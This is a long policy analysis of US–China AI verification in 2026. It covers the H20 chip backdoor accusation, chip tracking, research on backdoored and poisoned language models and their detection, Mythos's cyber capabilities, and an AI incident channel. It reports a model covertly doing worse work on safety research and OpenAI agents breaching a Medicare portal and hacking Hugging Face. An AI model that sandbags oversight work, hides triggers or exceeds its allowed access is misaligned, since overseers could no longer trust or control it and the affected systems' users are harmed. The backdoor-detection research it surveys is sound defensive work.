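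In 1975 the United States could threaten South Korea's loans and military protection, but neither the United States nor China has comparable leverage over the other. That alone would favour concealment. But the enforcer in Carnegie and Carson's account wants the rule to survive, whereas a rival may disclose a violation because it wants an excuse to abandon the rule or can use the violation politically, as the Reagan administration did with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

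Rivals also sometimes protect each other's secrets. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson argues that adversaries in limited wars may keep quiet about each other's covert operations because publicity creates pressure at home to escalate. Two governments that wanted to save an AI agreement could hide violations from their own legislatures for the same reason.

A confidential international body could protect sources, but it would be harder to secure than the IAEA. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but still found it useful to keep everyone else out. In an AI agreement, the governments best able to break in might be the main parties, whose conduct the evidence would be about.

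A government that finds a flaw in a rival's AI system could exploit it instead of reporting it. Green and Long's conditions mostly favour concealment, since the rival could usually repair the flaw easily once it knew. The case for reporting is stronger if others are likely to find the same flaw, which is more likely now that AI models can find zero-days in large numbers. It is also stronger if criminals could use the flaw to steal a dangerous model, because the finder would be in danger too. The government could send a warning through the incident channel agreed in September 2026, but this might reveal that it had been inside the rival's systems.

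### When governments do not control the news

Governments may have less chance to choose secrecy about AI than they had about nuclear weapons. Companies build most of the leading models and announce what the models can do. Claude Mythos first became public through a company's mistake, and private security firms exposed Stuxnet. Carnegie and Carson themselves suggest that social media and unauthorised leaks may make it harder for states to hide violations.

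This objection is strong for commercial models, because companies have to show them to customers and outside researchers can test them. It is much weaker for a secret model in a military laboratory, which has no customers and whose staff may go to prison for talking. Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

Leaks do not remove the need for intelligence. A document the Associated Press published in 2012 was of little use as evidence because outsiders knew too little about its origin. A government that could confirm a leak about a hidden training run would still have to decide whether confirming it was worth exposing its own sources.

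Leaks, however, make silence less valuable. Carnegie and Carson note that a government loses little by disclosing a secret that is about to come out anyway, so one that expects a leak within weeks may do better to disclose first. Whistleblower schemes would strengthen that incentive in countries where people can use them safely. Employees and journalists can expose secrets more freely in the United States than in China, so the public record of AI violations could contain more American cases even if China committed just as many.

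## Backdoors in AI chips and AI models

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The regulator published its accusation without any technical evidence, whereas governments in earlier cases had evidence and hesitated to publish it. More than a year later, nobody has publicly proved or disproved the accusation.

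### The accusation against the H20

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume H20 sales to China. The regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Its short notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point is evidence about the H20 itself, and the regulator described no test, component or incident.

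Both points probably go back to Washington's own debate about chip smuggling. That spring Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster wanted rules to verify where chips were and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced on 15 May, covered the location of chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

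Chinese officials could reasonably infer that Nvidia's chips had parts suitable for tracking and that some members of Congress wanted to use them. This is far from showing that chips already sold had a working backdoor. If American officials could already locate Nvidia's chips, they would have had little need for a law to help them find smuggled ones, although an intelligence agency might have kept such an ability from Congress.

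The suspicion of American tracking had some basis, however. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, to catch buyers who diverted them to China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, but not in the chips.

Nvidia immediately denied the accusation and a few days later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a secret way into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who discovered it could use it. That is a good reason not to build a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that nobody built one. Nvidia also had billions of dollars in sales at stake. Even a sincere denial would cover only what the company knew, and the Snowden documents had shown NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to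 customers and installing surveillance tools before delivery.

### What happened to sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before an American licence requirement stopped the trade. From August to October, when sales were legal again, it sold about $50 million. The company's finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

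The backdoor accusation was one of several possible causes. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip that August, but they also wanted customers for China's own chipmakers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had recently said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which reportedly angered Chinese leaders.

China's treatment of the H200, a more powerful chip from the same Hopper generation, gives a better idea of its motives. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China. A month later Beijing reportedly told companies to stop buying it while officials considered how to protect the domestic industry, then limited purchases to special cases (The Decoder, 2026). Sales were still frozen in May. Lutnick had told a Senate hearing that Beijing was trying to keep investment focused on its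 own chips (Quartz, 2026).

In July Beijing relented and let companies request a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained why they needed them, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The article also mentions cybersecurity worries and the wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that most of the chips the United States had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside mainland China.

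Beijing did not announce that the H200 had passed any security test. If it were convinced that the United States could switch off Nvidia's chips, it probably would not let two of its largest AI companies depend on them, though allowing only small numbers would limit the damage if the chips were switched off. The policy changes followed the shortage of chips more closely than news about their security, so industrial policy was probably the main reason for the restrictions and the fear of backdoors a lesser one.

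Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, although it had a licence and had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). By then the company was under heavy pressure in Washington over smuggling.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

Computers can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a question and the answer arrives *t* milliseconds later, the signal has made the journey twice, so

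distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow for other reasons. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that its owner cannot copy, or some other device near the server could answer for it.

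Nvidia already has software that uses such delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a system called Fleet Intelligence, which combines the delays with server data to check whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia first offered the tracking software to large cloud companies as a way to manage their equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) notes that the company had previously opposed tighter controls.

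Congress was meanwhile close to passing some kind of chip-tracking law. The draft Chip Security Act allowed tracking through data-centre inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster has nothing in writing.

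On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of those two bills would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Also on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a hearing that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

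The tracking would mostly affect third countries, since it is meant to catch chips sent on from them to China. In November the Commerce Department also restricted remote use of advanced American chips (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)) and began requiring licences for certain chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies in those countries are not involved in the dispute over the H20, but they may have to run American tracking software to get American chips.

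China is moving towards its own chip suppliers, but faster for some uses than others. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes technology analyst Chen Jing, who thinks the H20 and H200 chips already in China can support companies' existing operations for another six to 12 months. Chen says Chinese processors can do much of the work of running finished models, but training new ones is harder because thousands of chips must work together for months. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with reason to make the American controls look futile, so its report that training is harder is more credible.

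### When a check resembles a backdoor

A chip that can prove its location to the US government must contain a key its owner cannot read, run code its owner cannot change, and respond to outside requests. A backdoor might need the same three features. Unlike with a backdoor, the maker has announced the location check and limited what it does, but the owner can confirm only that the announced function exists. Ruling out hidden functions would require examining tens of billions of transistors and the maker's software, which Nvidia would not want to show to a rival country.

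In its 2025 reply, Nvidia accepted features like a phone owner's "remote wipe" because the user chooses them, but objected to controls built into hardware. That distinction has become harder to maintain since Fleet Intelligence became compulsory for some customers. They know that it is running and what it is for, so it is not a backdoor, but they cannot refuse it and remain customers.

Disclosing a backdoor is not enough to make buyers comfortable with it. In its reply, Nvidia mentioned the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government announced in 1993. The government planned to keep copies of the device's keys so that investigators could read messages. The plan was public, but researchers found flaws in the system and few people wanted to buy the device.

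The powers a feature gives an outsider matter more than whether the feature is public. A location check lets the American government see where a chip is, while a lock like the one Foster proposed in 2025 would let the government decide whether the chip works. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and prohibited features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip "without due process". This may not reassure foreign owners much, since American officials would apply the process and Congress could change the law later.

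Even the locations of a country's AI chips are sensitive, because a rival could use them to choose which buildings to bomb or hack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such information makes attacking more valuable to the country that holds it. Verification built into chips as part of a treaty would face the same objection, although both sides could then negotiate over the design and the keys.

### How a model can hide a trigger

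An AI model with a *model backdoor* behaves normally unless its input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the idea from image recognition, where researchers demonstrated it in the 2010s, to text. The trigger can be an odd word, but it can also be a writing style or a type of sentence structure, which a person reading the prompt would not notice.

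Models can acquire backdoors because they learn from examples. If the training examples consistently pair a signal with a certain response, a model may learn that pairing. Its other behaviour hardly changes, so it can still score well on ordinary tests. An expert can read a conventional program and may find the instructions that create a backdoor, but a model is a set of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably work out its behaviour from them.

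In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and often inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and one technique made it harder to find by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the study does not measure how often real models contain one.

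### A proof that some backdoors escape testing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but through a backdoor it can secretly sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

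Their broader result covers testers who can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. A dishonest trainer can produce an altered version of any model that these testers cannot practically tell from the original. They would have only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two versions differ. Finding one would amount to forging a digital signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do. Digital signatures also protect software updates and bank payments.

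If a backdoor's trigger depended on a 128-bit secret, a common length in cryptography, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible secrets. A tester who had tried a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in a trillion of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other result is more alarming but much narrower. They proved that a model can have a backdoor that no practical method can detect, even when the tester can see everything, including the model's internal numbers and its training data. The proof covers only a few simple kinds of learning, in which the trainer starts by drawing random numbers and can secretly choose them instead. It also relies on a less familiar assumption, that a certain problem about noisy data is too hard for computers to solve. The proof does not extend to large language models, which are far more complicated.

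*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a backdoor that works in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Even a tester with full access to the model cannot activate the backdoor without knowing the secret that triggers it, but the tester might notice that part of the model looks unusual.

These proofs show what a skilled and careful attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. They assume that the attacker controls the training or can alter the model afterwards. A government that trains its own model, or supervises the training and the random numbers used in it, is therefore much better protected than one that downloads a finished model and tests it.

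### What 250 documents can do

Outsiders may also be able to plant a backdoor, because companies train models on text from the public internet. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how much text an attacker would need in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on normal text mixed with a few poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

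In this study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. Larger models were no harder to attack, although many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

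The study did not show that the same number of documents would work on the most capable commercial models, which are much larger. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to write subtly insecure code or to give up its safety rules on command may take more. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the company's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive further training before the model's release.

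The study matters to governments because investigators who found a backdoor in an American or Chinese model could not assume that the company or its government had put it there. A criminal, a third country or a student with a few hundred web pages might have done it, and the company might not know.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive prompts

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its researchers asked the model to write code and varied irrelevant details in the prompts. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19 percent of the answers had serious security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. The model also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

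CrowdStrike did not call this a backdoor. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that training it to follow Chinese political rules might have made its code less secure as a side effect. Researchers have found that training other models on one kind of bad behaviour can make them behave badly on unrelated tasks. A saboteur would also want a more reliable effect than a rise of eight percentage points in flaws that were already common.

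Chance may explain part of the difference. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details on 50 coding tasks, five times each, for 250 answers per combination. If sensitive details had no effect and the answers were independent, the highest of the 121 results would still be about 25 percent. The Tibet figure is therefore less striking than it looks, although CrowdStrike also reported problems with other sensitive subjects.

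CrowdStrike had an interest in finding a problem, because it sells protection against this kind of threat and was assessing a Chinese competitor to American technology. The model is public, so others can repeat the test. Whatever the cause, a software buyer needs a separate check on the work of a model that writes flawed code a fifth of the time.

### Detection methods in 2026

Backdoors are easier to find when testers already know something about them. *ToxScreen* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming such knowledge and compares methods across several models, types of trigger and aims of attack. Testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by how often they set off the bad behaviour could recover the planted trigger. Three more sophisticated methods, which search for a string step by step, never recovered it. They instead found strings that make many models break their safety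 rules, which is a different weakness from the backdoor.

The simple method works only if the tester has a list that contains the trigger and recognises the bad behaviour when it appears. A list of strings would not include a trigger that is a writing style. Testers can also look for side effects, since some of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* had unusual results on tests of truthfulness and became easier to manipulate in general.

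*BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticizes two other detectors. One looks for answers the model gives with unusual confidence, but becomes impractical when there are many words to search or when one trigger can lead to several responses. The other tracks how the model's numbers shift during training, so it can mistake early poisoning for normal learning and miss a backdoor added afterwards. *BackFlush* proposes a rival method, so its researchers have a reason to stress these failings.

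Some of the more promising results come from examining a model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied small models with a harmless backdoor that, when triggered, switched their answers from English to French or German. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. Some features responded reliably to the trigger, which makes them useful for detecting it, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off certain other features did stop it, so a working detector may not show how to remove a backdoor. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, whereas a government checking a foreign model would not.

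*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tries to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers, on the theory that different backdoors use shared mechanisms inside a model. This may work for ordinary poisoning. The theoretical backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a harder case, because their designer could deliberately make them unlike any backdoor the defender knows.

A positive result from these methods can therefore be strong evidence against a supplier, especially if others can repeat it. A clean result mainly rules out crude backdoors and is only weak evidence that a skilled intelligence service hasn't planted one. Tests can also miss what a model is able to do, as OpenAI found in November 2026 when its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

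### Backdoors, suspicions and flaws

| Finding | Example | What investigators can show | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven backdoor | XZ Utils, 2024 | Where it is and what it does | Remove it, then look for who planted it |
| Unproven suspicion | H20 chips | That a backdoor is possible | Limit exposure and ask for specific evidence |
| Accidental flaw | Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | Where it is and how it arose | Tell the maker and install the fix |

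Proof that a backdoor exists may not reveal who is responsible. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of the Linux operating system. Anyone could read the code and confirm the discovery, and software distributors withdrew the affected versions within days. But the person who planted the backdoor had used a false name while spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer, so governments had no one to punish.

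A government first needs to find out what the backdoor exposed and for how long, and warn other users. If the evidence shows that a state was responsible, the government can go further and cancel contracts, impose sanctions or expel diplomats. It may be harder to prove that a weakness was deliberate than to prove that it exists, as with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

A government that suspects a backdoor should take precautions that make sense whether or not one exists. It can keep a foreign chip out of military systems while letting companies use it for ordinary work. It can also disconnect the data centre from outside networks, so that the chip can't receive remote commands or report its location. Disconnection would not prevent a failure if the chip was designed to fail on a certain date or needs regular permission to keep working. Similarly, a government can run a foreign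 model on domestic servers, restrict what it can access, and have people or a different supplier's model check its work.

The accuser should also say what evidence would settle the matter. China asked Nvidia for proof without publicly saying what would count, and no company can prove that a chip contains nothing hidden. Iraq faced a similar demand after 1991 and could not prove that it had secretly destroyed weapons. A company could more easily meet a request for access to specific software or for tests by a laboratory that both sides accept. If the accuser refuses every reasonable offer, other countries can fairly conclude that it wants the ban for another reason.

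Accidental flaws are far more common than proven backdoors, and treating every flaw as an attack would discourage companies from reporting them. In 2017, researchers told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in processors that could let one program read another's secrets. The chipmakers prepared fixes for about six months before the weaknesses became public in January 2018. Even this fairly cooperative process raised suspicions, because Intel had reportedly warned some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

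An unfixed flaw is as useful to a spy as a backdoor, so spies benefit from learning about flaws early. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Officials can use the reports to protect Chinese networks, but Western security companies suspect that the reports also reach the state's hackers. A foreign company that finds a flaw in its own product must choose between breaking Chinese law and giving a rival government a chance to use the flaw before customers have a fix.

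## The Mythos announcement and the US–China talks of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws within a few weeks, and that it would not release the model to the public. In the United States, someone who finds a flaw in another company's software mostly decides whom to tell, so Anthropic could largely choose who learned of these flaws.

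### What Mythos could do

Anthropic described many of the flaws as critical. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine simply by connecting to it.

Mythos improved on earlier models more in turning flaws into working attacks than in finding them, though building attacks is harder. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, built working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the "sandbox" that confines an attacker who breaks in, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos could take over an ordinary user's computer that easily.

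Outsiders could not check the thousands of flaws, because more than 99 percent of them still had no fix and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the reports it was holding back, so that it could later prove it had written them by April. The hashes did not show that the flaws were serious, but Anthropic had also paid security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

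The UK government's AI Security Institute got early access to Mythos and gave a more independent view. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute had been running the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models on equal terms. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and more significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

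The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no staff or monitoring software trying to stop the attack, so the test is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against a well-defended company.

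A newer version of Mythos later cleared all of the institute's attack simulations. By then the institute had twice revised its estimate of how fast these abilities were growing, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though two models are too few to tell whether the trend itself has changed. GPT-5.5 mattered as much as Mythos to other governments, because they could no longer think of these abilities as one company's invention and could reasonably expect Chinese developers to reach them too.

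### Who got the model

Anthropic gave Mythos to a consortium called Project Glasswing so that its members could fix their software before anyone else had a comparable model. The named partners were American and included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. For everyone else, Anthropic published a 244-page technical description. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

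Britain was the only foreign government known to have the model in April. Anthropic called the problem a "security priority for democratic states" in its announcement, and the company already barred users in China from its products.

Exclusion mattered because banks, hospitals and power companies run a lot of software written for them alone, and no Glasswing partner was going to search a German savings bank's payment system for flaws. An excluded country would still benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixed a flaw in a shared product, but it would have to search its own custom software with weaker tools.

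Financial officials reacted fastest. In the week of the announcement, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting about the model. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned publicly that it might increase cyber risk, and supervisors at the European Central Bank prepared to question banks about their defences. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to the model, partly to avoid distorting competition.

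Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, expected upheaval in how organisations deal with software flaws and considered access to such tools a question of European sovereignty. The European Commission met Anthropic several times that month without getting access to the model. These officials had learned that a private company in an allied country could decide how well protected they were. They had no complaint about Anthropic's conduct towards them, whereas Merkel had complained about the NSA's.

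*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that high-level concern about AI risks rose in China after the release, as it did in the United States. *The New York Times* reported in May that a representative of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic staff at a meeting in Singapore to give Beijing access to the model, and that the staff had refused. The newspaper also reported that one pro-Kremlin outlet in Russia had called the model worse than a nuclear bomb, though an outlet's headline is poor evidence of what the Russian government thought.

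### Incidents that came out late

Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, though there had been an accidental leak twelve days earlier. A government can also learn of an AI incident long after being affected by it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

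The breach revealed little new about what AI agents can do, since the Mythos tests had already shown much more. The delay of at least two months in disclosing it was more serious. Australia is one of the closest American allies, and its officials now had to wonder how many other incidents they had not heard about.

Governments have dealt with late notice before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires states to notify others promptly of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Fallout can be measured in the countries it reaches, so a government that keeps quiet will probably be caught. But an AI agent that copies records from a portal may leave nothing that its victim recognises,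 so the victim depends far more on being told.

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack became public much sooner, and Lim and Kok (2026) say in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it made calls for independent safety tests and common standards more urgent.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that AI got surprisingly little attention. China announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date, and the United States did not at first issue a matching statement. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments'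 accounts of the whole summit and finds that the US emphasized deals while China emphasized a doctrine.

During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol for keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors, and that China was willing to discuss this because the United States was ahead.

The cyber discussion in Beijing was unusually frank. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, he said that he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. CSIS calls Trump's comments unprecedented. Neither leader treated the other's spying as a reason to end the talks.

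On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

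The two countries reached an agreement within a week. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and the White House then published a summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the summary, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create the incident channel. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the name does not mean that the talks concern only systems far beyond human ability. China's statement also mentioned the channel and the November dialogue.

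Bessent gave the fullest official explanation of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

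Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told the APEC leaders the risks needed careful management but Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology. He objected in particular to "globalist" regulation, which he said the United States would not allow.

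The next day Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on the use of AI in war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a ship's missile defences, which often have to fire faster than a person can react, but the second probably would not.

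Either version goes further than the commitment of November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. The pledge would also be very hard to monitor. Satellite images can't show whether an officer chose a target or approved a list of targets drawn up by software, and a state could claim that a human was "involved" in both cases.

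### What would count as an incident

By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert system may not need a precise threshold. The 1986 nuclear convention covers accidents that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, without setting a numerical limit. But nuclear engineers already agreed roughly on what a dangerous release was, and nobody has an equivalent scale for AI.

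The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on the threshold for sending an alert. The Medicare breach did little direct damage and had no known connection with China, so a channel reserved for threats to national security would probably not have been used for it. Even an alert to Beijing would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to the channel. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. The platform is private and based outside China, but developers around the world use it, including in China, and the swarm of agents that attacked it was acting without instructions and could have moved on to other targets.

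The channel also depends on companies, because a government can only pass on what it knows. In the Medicare case, the affected government did not hear for months. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, names private-sector involvement as a missing element. If American or Chinese law does not make developers report incidents to their own government quickly, officials may have nothing to pass on until the press reports the incident.

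Phone lines between the two governments have a poor record in crises, because one side has had political reasons not to answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

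Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. In the first hours of a crisis, a runaway agent might look like a deliberate attack, and agreed contacts and procedures could help each side establish what had happened. That seems the best argument for the channel, and it would hold even if neither government ever volunteered anything embarrassing, because a government that had been attacked could still use the channel to ask the other about it.

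### Accusations and chip controls during the talks

Both governments kept accusing each other while they negotiated. The table lists the disclosures and disputes of 2026 alongside the steps in the talks.

| Date (2026) | Disclosure or dispute | Step in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| 13–15 May | | China announces an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit |
| June | OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | |
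| July | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | Reuters reports plans for the dialogue (21 July) |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying models | |
| 20 September | | United States proposes the alert system |
| 24–26 September | | Both countries announce the dialogue and channel |
| 16 November | United States tightens controls on chips and remote access | |
| 19 November | | Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen |

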